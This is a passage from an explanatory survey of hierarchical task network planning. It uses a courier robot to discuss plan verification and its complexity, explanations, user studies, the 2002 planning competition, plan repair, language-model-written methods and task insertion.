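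An author can check that the goal is reached by adding a goal formula, where the language allows one. Otherwise, they can end the initial network with an action that has the goal as its precondition and no effects. Every plan then ends with this technical step, as Höller and colleagues noted in their 2016 paper. In the formalism of Erol and colleagues, an author can also write a goal task, whose condition must be true when the task ends.

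Some formalisms also let authors declare preconditions and effects for compound tasks. The survey describes criteria for testing whether a method implements its task, so that authors can find and correct methods that don't match their intent. If deliver declares the effect "parcel in lab", a method without drop fails such a test before anyone runs the planner. The author still has to declare the right effect, and has to use the methods to restrict how the parcel gets to the lab, because the effect only specifies where it ends up.

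### Below the level of actions

The planner models an action as a set of preconditions and effects, and any fact the effects don't mention stays the same in the model. Prohibitions, costs, temporal rules and methods all work on this model. If the robot knocks the card onto the floor while driving into the hall, the rule "the card is always on the desk" is still satisfied in the model, because the effects listed for go-to-hall don't include the card.

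The courier's table of actions contains a related oversight. After wait-for-guard, the fact "door open" is true and no action ever makes it false, so the approved seven-action plan ends with the lab door open. No method includes a step for closing it. Any reader of the table could have noticed this, because the effect is in the model, and an author could fix it by adding a close-door action and one more line in each method for be-admitted. But a reviewer cannot learn from the model about effects it leaves out entirely, such as mud on the lab floor or a corridor blocked while the robot waits.

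The methods also don't determine how the robot carries out an action. The model of ask-guard requires the robot to be in the hall and has the effect that the guard knows of the request. The robot can carry out this action by asking politely or by claiming a permission it doesn't have, and the program that controls its speech decides which. If the author had modelled the whole admission procedure as one action, get-into-lab, that program would also have chosen between the card and the guard, and the planner would have returned the same four-step plan in either case.

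An author can restrict the means further by splitting actions into smaller ones. Ask-guard could become state-name, state-purpose and show-delivery-note, and a method could then require all three. Some detail will always remain inside the smallest actions, so the author has to decide which details matter enough to model and leave the rest to whoever builds the controller.

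## What can people inspect, check and change?

Anyone can read the courier's three methods before the robot moves and see that it will never take the guard's card. Once the planner has returned a plan, a reader can also see from the decomposition tree which method added each step. Predicting the plan for an untried state is a separate and often harder task. The courier example doesn't show this difficulty, because at most one method ever applies and a reader can work out every plan in their head.

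People can rule out some actions by reading the methods. Starting from the initial task, they can list every task in its methods, then every task in those tasks' methods, until the list stops growing. An action that isn't on the list can't occur in any plan, whatever the state. A short program can compile the list even for a library of thousands of methods. An action on the list may still never occur, because the methods that contain it may never be usable. Determining whether any plan contains it is at least as hard as determining whether a plan exists at all, as Brand and colleagues point out.

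### Could the methods have produced this plan?

Plan verification means deciding, from a planning problem and a finished sequence of actions, whether the sequence is a plan for the problem. In classical planning, the verifier runs the actions in the model and looks at the final state. The courier's five-action sequence (pick-up, go-to-hall, take-card, enter-with-card, drop) passes. For an HTN, the verifier also has to find a decomposition that yields the sequence. It can work backwards, replacing any stretch of steps that matches a method with the compound task that the method breaks down:

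```
pick-up  go-to-hall  sign-register  ask-guard  wait-for-guard  enter-open-door  drop
pick-up  go-to-hall  be-admitted                                                drop
deliver
```

Before the first replacement, the verifier confirms that the robot has no badge at that point, since the register method applies only then. The sequence shrinks to the initial task, so it passes. The five-action sequence fails because no method contains take-card, so no replacement can include that action. A seven-action sequence in which the robot asks the guard before signing also fails because the method puts the signature first, even though every action is executable and the parcel arrives. Behnke, Höller and colleagues (2016) point out in *Change the Plan* that planners can generate solutions users don't like. People therefore rearrange plans by hand, and they would want to know if the new order violates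 a method's ordering.

Working backwards like this is parsing, which a compiler does when it checks a program against a grammar. If every method is totally ordered, each compound task accounts for an unbroken stretch of the sequence, much as a phrase does in a sentence. *On Total-Order HTN Plan Verification with Method Preconditions* (Lin, Behnke and colleagues, 2023) bases its verifier on CYK, a standard parsing algorithm. Starting with the shortest stretches, CYK records which symbols of the grammar (here, tasks) could have produced each one, using its records for shorter stretches. A sequence of $n$ actions contains $n(n+1)/2$ stretches, or 28 for the courier's seven actions, so the table grows quadratically and the check takes polynomial time.

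Without a total order, steps from different tasks can interleave, and the stretches no longer line up with tasks. Behnke, Höller and Biundo (2015), in *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification*, proved that the problem is then NP-complete. Their proof encodes a known hard puzzle about graphs, which is easier to picture as a building with five rooms and six corridors, each corridor joining two rooms. Can someone choose three rooms so that every corridor ends in at least one of them? The library has one action per room, which is to visit it, and the sequence to verify contains six visits to every room, thirty in all. The initial task breaks down into these tasks, in no particular order:

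- six corridor tasks, each of which becomes one visit to either end of its corridor;
- two "leave out" tasks, each of which becomes six visits to a single room;
- twelve filler tasks, each of which becomes one visit to any room.

The sequence has only six visits to each room, and each "leave out" task uses all six visits to the room it picks, so the two tasks must pick different rooms. The corridor tasks must then use the other three rooms, which works only if every corridor touches at least one of them. The fillers account for the remaining visits. A verifier that handled every such sequence quickly would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly, and nobody knows a fast general algorithm for the puzzle. The library has no preconditions, effects or recursion, so all the difficulty comes from working out which task each visit belongs to.

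Behnke and colleagues show that verifying a partially ordered plan remains NP-complete even if the verifier receives the list of decompositions, because it still has to match up steps that share a name. A planner can avoid this problem by numbering the steps of its plan and putting the same numbers at the leaves of the decomposition tree. The verifier then only has to check each decomposition in turn.

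### What verifiers can handle

Existing HTN plan verifiers translate the verification problem into a formula for a SAT solver, turn it into a new HTN planning problem, or adapt a parsing algorithm (Lauer, Lin and Bercher, 2025, *Tight Bounds for Lifted HTN Plan Verification and Bounded Plan Existence*). Schwartz and Wolter (2026, *HTN Plan Verification by Qualitative Temporal Reasoning*) have since added an encoding for partially ordered networks that turns verification into a problem about how events relate in time, and proved the encoding correct.

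The polynomial bound for totally ordered methods applies only after a program has replaced every variable in the methods with every possible object. A method with five parameters and a hundred objects to choose from has ten billion versions. Lauer and colleagues analysed verification on methods as people write them, with the variables still in place, and found it PSPACE-complete if every method has at least one subtask and EXPTIME-complete if methods may be empty, even when every method is totally ordered. In the 2023 planning competition, 11 of the 24 totally ordered domains and 8 of the 11 partially ordered domains had no empty methods.

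Interleaving can also make a method's preconditions false before its first action. SHOP2 prevents this by following each method immediately with one of its own subtasks. *But It Was True When I Checked* (2026) shows how to express preconditions tied to a method's first action in standard partially ordered HTN planning, so that planners without built-in support for them can enforce them too.

### What a pass proves

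Passing verification proves only that a plan follows the methods. If the author has added the careless do-anything task from the previous section, the five-action card plan also passes, because do-anything can generate any sequence. Verification catches errors in the planner and unauthorised edits to the plan, but not bad plans that the methods allow.

A pass also doesn't show which method produced a step. Suppose the author gives be-admitted a third method, for parcels that need a signature, with the same four steps as the register method. The seven-action sequence now fits two decomposition trees, so if the lab wants to know after an incident which rule the robot was following, it needs the tree that the planner recorded. The sequence doesn't even show that a planner was involved, because an employee steering the robot by remote control could have produced the same seven actions.

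Supervising a robot while it works requires a different check, because the monitoring program has to decide whether the actions so far could be the beginning of some plan. This is easy for the courier. No plan begins with pick-up, go-to-hall, take-card, so the program could stop the robot before it uses the card. Behnke and colleagues proved that the question is only semi-decidable in general. A search will eventually confirm a legitimate beginning, but it may run forever on an illegitimate one, which is when the monitor needs to raise an alarm. People who write methods and want this kind of supervision have a strong reason to keep the methods totally ordered, because the question is then always decidable.

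### Why is this step in the plan?

Bercher, Biundo and colleagues (2014), in *Plan, Repair, Execute, Explain*, built an assistant that guides people through connecting a satellite receiver, a Blu-ray player, an amplifier and a television. Its planner combines methods with causal links, which record that one step supplies a fact that another step needs. When a user asks why a step is there, the system constructs a proof that the step is necessary. Steps from the original problem are necessary by definition, and two rules cover the rest:

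$$CR(p,\varphi,p') \wedge N(p') \Rightarrow N(p) \qquad\qquad DR(p,m,p') \wedge N(p') \Rightarrow N(p)$$

$N(p)$ means that step $p$ is necessary. $CR(p,\varphi,p')$ means that $p$ supplies the fact $\varphi$ to step $p'$, and $DR(p,m,p')$ means that method $m$ introduced $p$ when the planner broke down $p'$. The simplest way to turn the proof into an answer is to attach a sentence template to each rule.

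By the first rule, the courier robot does go-to-hall because it has to be in the hall to sign the register. No other step uses the signature, so the first rule can't explain sign-register. By the second rule, the robot signs because signing is part of being admitted without a badge, which is part of delivering. The explanation goes no further than the author's decision to include the step, so anyone who wants to know what the signature is for has to ask a person.

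The causal rule would explain the forbidden plan just as easily. The robot took the card to get into the lab, and it had to be in the lab to drop the parcel. Such an explanation can be correct without justifying the means. "Necessary" also means necessary to the plan at hand, so another plan might not need the same step.

The tree is less useful for explaining why the robot didn't do something else. Suppose the courier has a badge, the badge reader is broken, and the author's badge and register methods both apply. The planner tries the badge method, finds that swipe-badge can't run, and uses the register method instead. The finished tree contains the register method but not the failed attempt, so a system that should explain this choice also has to log the rejected alternatives. Bercher and colleagues cite an experiment by Lim and colleagues in which "why" and "why not" explanations improved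 people's understanding the most, though only "why" explanations raised their trust.

### Do people understand plans and methods better?

Bercher and colleagues tested their explanations in a randomised experiment with 59 people. Everyone followed the same recorded instructions for connecting the home theatre, with photographs that highlighted the ports. The treatment group of 30 also saw two explanations at fixed points, while the control group of 29 saw none. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 5 how certain they were that their setup met the requirements.

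| | Control | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty that the setup is right (of 5) | 4.66 | 4.50 |
| Overall rating of the system (of 30) | 27.4 | 25.8 |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and both are the opposite of what the researchers predicted. Certainty was already close to the maximum without explanations, which left little room for improvement. It was also a poor measure of understanding, since some participants said they were certain even though they had forgotten some of the cables. The researchers suggest that unrequested explanations may have annoyed people, especially when they could turn on the television to see whether it worked. The longer explanation traced the video signal from device to device, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a decomposition tree helps.

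Compound tasks have no effects of their own, so a reader who wants to know what be-admitted does to the world has to trace every method down to its actions. *Revealing Hidden Preconditions and Effects of Compound HTN Planning Tasks* (Olz, Biundo and Bercher, 2021), also from Ulm, defines preconditions and effects that a program can infer for compound tasks in totally ordered domains. A guaranteed effect, for instance, is a fact that holds after every executable way of carrying out the task but is false in at least one state where the task can start.

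For be-admitted, the guaranteed effects are "robot in lab" and "door open". The door stays open because of the oversight in the courier's table of actions, which has no action that closes the lab door. Tracing the steps by hand would also reveal this, but a list of effects shows it next to the task's name. The list doesn't include "robot's name in register", because the badge method skips the register. An author who believed that every visitor signs would notice the omission.

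Computing these inferred effects exactly is, in general, as hard as deciding whether a totally ordered problem has a plan, so the researchers also provide a relaxed version that takes polynomial time. *More than a Name?* (Bercher, Höller and colleagues, 2016) discusses declared effects, which record what the author intended. Inferred effects complement them by showing what the methods do.

*ChatHTN* (2025), a planner that consults a language model for decompositions, checks declared effects during planning. After the steps of a compound task, it inserts an action that changes nothing and has the task's declared effects as its preconditions, so planning can't continue unless the steps have achieved those effects. But if the language model proposed taking the guard's card as a way of being admitted, the plan would still pass a check for "robot in lab".

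Olz, Wierzba and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Improving the Comprehension of HTN Planning Domains*, tested whether inferred preconditions and effects help people understand planning domains. They recruited 200 people with programming skills, gave them a short tutorial on HTN planning, and showed them methods for a robot arm to draw the letters L and U on a grid of nine positions. Participants then had to say which positions the arm would have visited by the end. The half who saw the inferred preconditions and effects next to the compound tasks made a median of 6 mistakes, against 8 for the other half ($p = .03$, one-sided test for improvement).

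The benefit is modest, and none of the three questions showed a significant difference on its own. The group with the extra information still made six mistakes, even though their diagrams contained the answers. About two thirds of participants reported trouble understanding or completing the task, and the researchers name an inadequate tutorial as one possible reason. The study supports displaying effects, but it also suggests that even a small method library can confuse people who know how to program.

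There is little controlled evidence that people find authored methods easy to understand. Neither experiment asked participants to predict a planner's choice in a new state, or compared methods with a classical model of the same problem. In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026) started from the observation that, even for plans in general, nobody knew whether people use abstractions when they explain why one plan is better than another.

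### Predicting the plan in a new state

The plans a large library produces are hard to predict because choices multiply. Ten compound tasks with three methods each allow 59,049 combinations of methods. Preconditions rule out many of them in any given state, but a reader has to work out which, and a precondition may depend on what earlier steps did. Recursive methods also allow plans of unlimited length. In the truck domain with three methods for getting to a place, a reader can be sure that every route is a chain of drives along existing roads, but has to search the map as the planner does to predict the route.

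Method order also matters. If the badge and register methods both apply, a planner that tries methods in order uses whichever comes first in the file. The planner in the video game *Horizon Zero Dawn* likewise considers the alternatives within a method from top to bottom, according to Guerrilla Games' *The AI of Horizon Zero Dawn*. A reader who knows the methods but not the planner's settings can work out which plans are permitted but may wrongly predict which one the planner will choose.

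Small edits can have effects far from where the author makes them. Suppose the courier's author fixes the open door by adding close-door at the end of both methods for be-admitted. The library's only method for returning to the depot begins with exit-open-door, which worked because every delivery left the door open. After the fix, the planner reports failure for any job made up of a delivery and a return. Each method looks sensible on its own, and a reviewer who approved the edit would have had no reason to check the method for returning.

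A change in the world can have the same effect even if no one edits the method library. If the lab issues the robot a badge, the planner switches to the badge method and the robot's name stops appearing in the register. Every plan still passes verification, and the fire brigade discovers the missing entries only if it compares the register with the deliveries.

Authors can catch some of these surprises by testing. They can keep a file of states with an approved plan for each, then rerun the planner after every edit and check the approved plans against the new methods. If an approved plan no longer passes, the edit has excluded it. If it still passes but the planner returns a different plan, the edit has changed which plan the planner selects. The close-door edit would fail this test if someone had thought to include a delivery followed by a return.

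## What does authoring cost, in effort and in flexibility?

An HTN planner needs someone to write methods in addition to the action descriptions that a classical planner needs, and it fails in any situation the author forgot to cover. The 2002 International Planning Competition gives some idea of how much this work helps, because planners with and without hand-written knowledge attempted many of the same problems.

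### What hand-written knowledge bought in 2002

Fourteen planners entered the 3rd International Planning Competition, and three of them relied on knowledge that their teams wrote for each domain. SHOP2 used HTN methods, while TLPlan and TALplanner used temporal logic rules that mark certain states as bad. The other eleven had only the descriptions of the actions. *The 3rd International Planning Competition* (Long and Fox, 2011) reports the results for all fourteen. The table lists the three hand-coded planners and the three automatic ones that solved the most problems.

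| Planner | Written for each domain | Solved | Attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHOP2 | methods | 899 | 904 |
| TLPlan | rules | 894 | 894 |
| TALplanner | rules | 610 | 610 |
| LPG | nothing | 372 | 428 |
| MIPS | nothing | 331 | 508 |
| FF | nothing | 307 | 360 |

The totals overstate the gap, because the organisers offered 904 problems to the hand-coded planners and only 508 to the automatic ones. Long and Fox's table shows that FF, an automatic planner, solved 70 of the 76 additional large problems it tried, although they describe those problems as beyond any automatic planner.

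Long and Fox compared the best hand-coded and automated planners on the smaller problems, which both groups attempted. The hand-coded planner was consistently faster in all four main categories ($p < 0.001$), but neither kind produced consistently better plans. TALplanner's plans finished sooner than LPG's when steps could run in parallel, LPG's plans were better than TLPlan's when actions had fixed durations, and the other categories showed no significant difference. Long and Fox couldn't fully explain the speed advantage, because in several domains the rules that people usually write seem to exclude only states that FF's automatic heuristic already excludes.

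Hand-written knowledge improved quality most clearly in a set of satellite problems. The goal usually specified only each satellite's final direction, while a separate score measured how much data the satellites had collected. FF reached the goals in as few steps as it could and collected nothing. MIPS collected a little after careful adjustment. SHOP2 and TLPlan collected far more because their hand-written knowledge included how to collect data. Long and Fox ran no statistical tests on these results because they came from a single set of problems in one domain, but they show how much an author can add when the goal leaves out the purpose of the job.

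### What the knowledge cost to write

Long and Fox planned to measure the effort of writing such knowledge but found no useful way to do so. They report that the organisers released the problems over two months, and that the hand-coding teams had to study each domain, then write and test their rules in intense sessions. One competitor told them that the results would have been significantly worse with less time. These teams were researchers using planners they had built themselves, so a company writing its first methods would probably be slower.

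Some of the authoring work came from limits of the planner. SHOP2 had no built-in way to represent actions that take time, so Nau and colleagues rewrote the actions by hand to record when each changeable fact was last read or altered. With these records, the planner can work out that a plane may refuel while passengers board, since neither action moves the plane. The rewriting made the model longer. In the refuelling action they print, seven of the fourteen lines of preconditions only calculate timing.

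Describing a domain with HTN methods can be easier than describing it for a classical planner. Nau and colleagues found it fairly straightforward to describe UM-Translog-2, a complicated transport domain, as an HTN. Their group then needed several months to express it in PDDL, the standard language for classical planning, so that the other competitors could use it.

Some researchers objected to hand-written knowledge on principle. *HTN planning* (Georgievski and Aiello, 2015) describes a dispute after the 2000 competition about whether giving a planner such knowledge was "cheating". The complaint is reasonable if the aim is to find the best search program, because the results depend on both the quality of the planner and the skill of the people who wrote its rules. Long and Fox say they could not separate the two. The complaint matters much less to a lab that writes methods so that its robot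 can sign the register.

The 2002 scores are now mostly of historical interest. According to *Provenance-Based Assessment of Plans in Context* (2020), HTN planners had not competed since. They returned in 2020 in separate tracks where every planner receives the same methods, so recent competitions compare search programs rather than the people who write methods. In 2023 the winners of all six HTN tracks were built on PANDA, as were five of the six runners-up, according to a workshop volume from ICAPS (2024), the main conference on automated planning. General-purpose search now works within the limits an author sets, so the author has less reason to write search advice and can concentrate on which procedures are acceptable.

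### A bridge program that considered only known tactics

HTN planning had an early commercial success in bridge. The declarer plays two of the four hands and can't see how the opponents' 26 cards are divided. There are 10,400,600 possible divisions, so a program can't examine every legal card in every layout. Smith, Nau and Throop (1998), in *Computer Bridge*, started from the tactics that bridge books already describe. In a finesse, for example, the declarer plays a fairly high card in the hope that the opponent who has already played holds the missing higher one.

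*Total-Order Multi-Agent Task-Network Planning for Contract Bridge*, by Smith and colleagues, describes a program that uses bridge tactics written as task networks. The program builds a game tree, a branching record of possible moves and replies, by choosing from the available tactics instead of all possible moves. Tignum 2, a program from the same line of work, searched about 8,700 moves per deal on average, which took 27.5 seconds on a workstation of the time.

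The group added the technique to Bridge Baron, an existing commercial program, and the new version won the world championship for bridge programs in July 1997. Smith, Nau and Throop describe the win in *Success in Spades* (1998), credit the technique with helping to achieve it, and report that every later release kept the technique. The win doesn't show how much the tactics contributed compared with the rest of the product. Bridge also suited the approach unusually well, because experts had spent decades writing down the tactics. The program could never find a good play that fitted none of those tactics.

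### How a set of methods goes wrong

After mistakes got SHOP disqualified from two domains in 2000, its developers wrote a program that translates PDDL actions into SHOP2's notation. This gave them a correct starting point for the actions, but they still had to add the methods by hand.

| Mistake | Example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Missing case | The robot is already in the hall with the parcel, but the only method for deliver begins with pick-up in the depot | The planner reports failure on an easy job |
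| Precondition too weak | The badge method accepts any badge, including an expired one | The plan looks fine, but the door stays shut |
| Methods that clash | A closing-up task locks the register in a safe, and the register method needs it on the desk | Each task works alone, but the planner may fail when a job contains both |
| Missing step | A method for moving a block to the table leaves out lifting it off the stack | The planner returns a plan that doesn't do the job, with no error message |

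A missing case is annoying but safe, since the robot does nothing. It is also fairly easy to find. Whenever SHOP2 enters or leaves a chosen method, it can print the current state and whether the method succeeded, so the author can see where the search failed.

A weak precondition may do no harm if the action checks the missing condition. If swipe-badge requires a valid badge, the planner rejects the method and tries another. If neither the method nor the action mentions the expiry date, the problem appears only when the robot is at the door. The clash over the register depends on the order of the tasks. If the author left the order open, the planner can deliver first and close up afterwards, but if the author put closing up first, no plan exists, even though both methods are correct.

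Leaving out a step is the most dangerous mistake in the table because it goes unnoticed until someone looks at the result, unless the author has added a goal formula or declared effects.

### When the world departs from the plan

A robot can get stuck halfway through a job even if its method library has no mistakes. Plan repair changes the rest of a plan after something unexpected happens. Earlier research found that planning again from scratch was slower and more disruptive, since people are confused when a small upset changes the whole plan. Any repair has to stay within the authored methods, but researchers disagree about what this means for steps the robot has already carried out.

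Suppose the guards change shifts after the courier robot has signed the register and asked the guard. The new guard knows nothing about the request, so wait-for-guard can't run. Under the strict definition, the finished steps and the new ones must together form a plan that the methods could have produced. The register method contains one signature and one request, so no repair exists. Under the permissive definition, the robot may restart any method from its beginning if the method's preconditions hold. It signs again, asks the new guard, waits, enters and drops the parcel, but the register now has two entries for one robot, and a plan verifier would reject the full sequence.

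*A Comparative Analysis of Plan Repair in HTN Planning* (Goldman, Zaidins and colleagues, ICAPS workshop volume) compares three systems that differ on this point. Its example for the permissive definition is a traveller who takes a bus to the train station and finds it closed. A sensible repair is to take another bus to the airport and fly, but the strict definition forbids this because no method for travelling between cities contains both bus rides. Its example for the strict definition is a driver in a city that charges a toll for every stretch of road. Only the structure of the methods ensures that the driver makes as many payments as there are stretches, so a repair that kept some steps from an abandoned method could leave tolls unpaid.

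The three systems work as follows:

- Rewrite follows the strict definition. It turns the repair into a new HTN problem whose plans must begin with the actions already carried out, then gives that problem to an ordinary planner.
- SHOPFixer follows the permissive definition. While planning, it records which step supplies which fact to which later step, so it can tell at once whether a disturbance matters. It then redoes the smallest part of the decomposition tree around the first step that the disturbance breaks.
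- IPyHOPPER also follows the permissive definition but keeps no such records. It simulates the rest of the plan until something fails, then tries other decompositions, working up the tree one level at a time.

Goldman and colleagues tested the three systems on three domains from older planning competitions, which involved satellites, planetary rovers and a factory that tries to limit how many orders are open at once. They injected one random disturbance, such as a camera losing its calibration, into each plan and repeated this 50 times for every problem. All three systems received the same plans and disturbances.

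| Domain | Disturbed plans | SHOPFixer failed | IPyHOPPER failed | Rewrite failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 15–40%, depending on the problem |
| Rovers | 1,000 | 35 | 97 | 99 |
| Factory | 1,500 | 0 | 13 | 0 |

(SHOPFixer's figure for the rovers comes from the paper's text. The success rates in its table add up to only 27 failures.)

Most of Rewrite's failures follow from its strict definition of repair. In the satellite domain, the methods always put an observation directly after a calibration. If an instrument loses its calibration before the observation, that definition allows no second calibration, while the other two systems calibrate again. Rewrite never timed out in that domain and correctly reported that no strict repair existed. In the rovers domain, by contrast, 78 of IPyHOPPER's 97 failures were timeouts, because it tries many parts of the tree unrelated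 to the problem.

Rewrite was also the slowest in every domain, but this is weak evidence against the strict approach. Its inventors had no working version, so Goldman and colleagues had to program it themselves, and they warn readers not to rely on its speed results. Members of their team had also built the other two systems. The results are more useful for judging how often the definition matters, and it mattered a great deal in the satellite domain.

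The experiment also required extra authoring, because most domain models are written for planning rather than execution and don't include ways to recover. In the factory domain, the researchers had to add an action that returns a started order to the waiting list. Without it, their disturbances would have made some problems impossible to repair. They point out that methods written to steer the planner tightly towards a good plan usually leave it few alternatives when something goes wrong.

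The courier's author could handle the shift change by adding a method for a robot that has already signed the register, with the steps ask-guard, wait-for-guard and enter-open-door. The original register method would then need a precondition that the robot hasn't signed yet. Under the permissive definition, the robot would ask the new guard without signing twice. Handling this one kind of interruption takes one new method and one changed precondition, and the author would have to think of the other kinds too.

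### Can a language model write the methods?

Language models might reduce this work by turning written descriptions into methods. Puerta-Merino, Núñez-Molina and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs*, built a software library, L2HP, to do this. It gives a language model an English description of a planning problem and a template to fill in. A parser then converts the completed template into a formal model, and a planner tries to solve it. The researchers tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 2,270 problems from PlanBench, a set of planning tasks for testing language models. Each problem was modeled twice, once as a classical problem in PDDL and once as an HTN problem in HDDL.

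| | Classical models | HTN models |
|---|---|---|
| The parser could read the answer | 757 (33%) | 903 (40%) |
| The planner could load the model | 461 (20%) | 30 (1.3%) |
| The planner found a plan | 401 (18%) | 17 (0.75%) |

The language model filled in the template about equally badly for classical and HTN models. At the next step, about 60% of the readable classical models were valid, but only about 3% of the HTN models were. The 17 is an upper limit on the number of correct HTN models, because the planner may have solved a different problem from the one described. The block-moving method in the table of mistakes comes from Puerta-Merino and colleagues' examples. They have no automatic way to detect that kind of error, since a plan that differs from the reference plan can still be right.

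These numbers probably understate what current models can do. Gemini 2.0 Flash is an old model, and it had one attempt per problem and saw no error messages. When a language model writes classical planning models, the library that L2HP extends can already return errors for it to correct, but the experiment didn't use this feature. All 600 HTN answers for the Blocksworld domain failed to parse, which suggests trouble with the format as much as with planning.

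The test was also an odd match for HTN planning. PlanBench describes the available actions in detail but contains no procedures, so the language model had to invent the whole hierarchy. A lab that already has a written visitor policy would give it much more to work with. And if a language model invents the methods, they contain its idea of acceptable means until a person has checked them. (Programs can also learn methods from plan traces, which raises the same need for checking.)

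### Writing only some of the methods

Authors can save effort by writing an incomplete set of methods. Alford, Kuter and Nau showed in 2009 that a program can translate methods into PDDL, so that an ordinary classical planner can use them, and that even a partial set helps the planner considerably. Authors can write methods for the parts of a job where they have guidance to give and let the planner search for the rest.

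For the courier, the translation could add facts that record the robot's progress through admission. Of the admission steps, only sign-register is allowed at first. Signing makes ask-guard the next permitted step, and so on until enter-open-door. The author leaves pick-up, go-to-hall and drop unrestricted, and allows the remaining actions only as part of a method. The goal is again "parcel in lab". The shortest plan is then the same seven-action plan, although the author wrote no method for deliver.

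The robot that is already in the hall with the parcel, which got stuck in the table of mistakes, now has a plan. It signs, asks, waits, enters and drops the parcel. The author did not have to anticipate this case, because the planner works out which of the unrestricted actions are still needed.

Nau and colleagues suggest a similar way to save effort in SHOP2: an author who is short of time could write simple methods and have the planner search them for a low-cost plan. In their trials with the competition methods, a full search took longer than they were willing to wait, except on the smallest problems.

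Partial methods save the most effort where the means don't matter, but the author has to decide which actions can be left unrestricted. If the courier's author had left take-card and enter-with-card unrestricted, the planner would have gone back to the five-action plan with the guard's card. Similarly, if someone adds an action such as slipping in behind a member of staff, and new actions are unrestricted by default, the planner will use it whenever it shortens the plan, however carefully the author wrote the admission procedure. With a partial set of methods, the lab therefore has to keep every new action unavailable until someone has approved it.

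## What changes when the planner may add steps of its own?

An author who writes only some of the methods leaves parts of the job to the planner. Task insertion also lets the planner add actions inside the authored procedures. *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion*, by Thomas Geier and Pascal Bercher, defined it formally in 2011. The planner decomposes the initial task network until only actions remain, as in ordinary HTN planning, but the result doesn't have to be executable. The planner may then add other actions before, between or after the authored ones until the whole sequence can run. It can't remove an authored action or break the authored order.

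*Parsing-based Planner for Totally Ordered HTN Planning with Task Insertion* (Pantůčková and Barták, 2025) gives a small example. A truck is at location 1, a package is at location 2, and the customer is at location 3. The method for delivering the package has only two steps, loading at location 2 and unloading at location 3. Ordinary HTN planning fails because the truck is not at location 2. With task insertion, the planner adds a drive before each step. The person who wrote the method specified the loading and unloading but not the route.

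### The guard is away again

The courier's planner found no plan when nobody was at the desk, because ask-guard requires the guard to be there. Suppose the robot gains three actions that no method mentions.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| sound-alarm | robot in hall, alarm silent | guard at desk; alarm no longer silent |
| find-phone | robot in hall | robot has phone |
| page-guard | robot has phone | guard at desk |

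The shortest plan now depends on what the planner may add.

| What the planner may do | Shortest plan with the guard away | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| use the methods only | none | – |
| insert find-phone and page-guard | pick-up, go-to-hall, sign-register, **find-phone, page-guard**, ask-guard, wait-for-guard, enter-open-door, drop | 9 |
| insert any action | pick-up, go-to-hall, sign-register, **sound-alarm**, ask-guard, wait-for-guard, enter-open-door, drop | 8 |
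| ignore the methods (classical planning) | pick-up, go-to-hall, take-card, enter-with-card, drop | 5 |

The robot could also fetch the guard before it signs without making the plan longer. Any plan with insertion needs at least eight actions, because it must include all seven authored actions and at least one more to bring the guard back. Only sound-alarm brings the guard back in a single step, so a planner that looks for the shortest plan will choose it.

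In ordinary HTN planning, the courier's methods require the robot to sign the register and prevent it from doing anything the author didn't list. If the planner may insert steps, the robot must still sign, ask and wait, but it may also take any other action in the model. The author can limit these additions by choosing which actions the planner may insert. In the table, a list of two such actions determines whether the plan includes a phone call or an evacuation.

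Task insertion can add a step that a method lacks, but it can't remove one that the method doesn't need. If the robot starts in the hall with the parcel already in hand, the method for deliver still requires pick-up in the depot, and no action takes the robot back there. The planner also won't add a missing step unless something else depends on it. If the author forgot drop, the planner would insert it only if something in the problem required the parcel to be in the lab, such as a final technical step with that precondition. The planner has more freedom when the author writes fewer steps. If that final step is the only authored task, planning with task insertion is classical planning, as Geier and Bercher point out.

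Inserted actions can also change which obligations apply. Suppose there is a spare badge in the desk drawer and an action, borrow-badge, that gives it to the robot. The badge method requires only the fact "robot has badge", so a planner that may insert any action can return pick-up, go-to-hall, borrow-badge, swipe-badge, enter-open-door, drop. This plan follows the badge method and has six actions, one fewer than the register procedure, so the robot would borrow the badge every day and never sign the register, even with the guard at the desk. An author who permits insertion therefore has to check which method preconditions the insertable actions can make true.

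### Why insertion makes the problem easier

Plan existence is undecidable for HTN planning in general, but it becomes decidable when the planner may insert steps without restriction, even though the planner then has more options to consider. Geier and Bercher's proof limits how long the shortest plan can be.

A planner that can insert actions never needs a decomposition tree in which a task contains itself. If a compound task appears again inside its own decomposition, we can replace the outer copy with the inner one and discard everything the tree produced between them. The smaller tree still follows the methods, and the planner can recover the original plan by inserting the discarded actions where they used to be. If there are $|C|$ compound tasks and no method has more than $b$ subtasks, the trees without such repetition produce at most $b^{|C|}$ actions.

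The second part deals with the inserted actions. Between one authored action and the next, the planner never needs to pass through the same state twice, because it could cut out the loop. With $|L|$ facts there are $2^{|L|}$ possible states. A problem that has any plan at all therefore has one with at most

$$b^{|C|}\,(2^{|L|}+1)$$

actions. For the courier, with two compound tasks, methods of up to four steps and fifteen facts, this comes to 524,304 actions for a job that needs eight. The limit is far too generous to be a practical search depth, but it is finite, so a program can check every candidate up to that length and then answer no.

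The undecidability proof that uses calls and matching answers also fails when the planner can insert steps. The planner can supply a missing answer itself, so the two tasks no longer have to produce the same string.

The same freedom weakens some obligations. The receptionist's two methods keep arrivals and departures balanced. But if the planner may insert both actions, it can choose the method that does nothing and insert three arrivals and one departure, so any sequence of the two actions is a plan. Insertion preserves only the shortest version of the procedure, without its repetitions.

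Alford, Bercher and Aha (2015), in *Tight Bounds for HTN Planning with Task Insertion*, determined the problem's computational complexity. The table compares their results with those for planning without insertion.

| Methods | No insertion, any recursion | No insertion, no recursion | Insertion, any recursion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total order, no variables | EXPTIME | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Partial order, no variables | undecidable | NEXPTIME | NEXPTIME |
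| Total order, variables | 2-EXPTIME | EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE |
| Partial order, variables | undecidable | 2-NEXPTIME | 2-NEXPTIME |

The prefix "2-" adds one more level of exponential growth. The last two columns are identical, which fits the argument about cutting out loops, because recursion adds nothing the planner has to search once it can insert actions. The problem is still hard, and Brand and colleagues list task insertion among the restricted settings in which HTN planning remains intractable.

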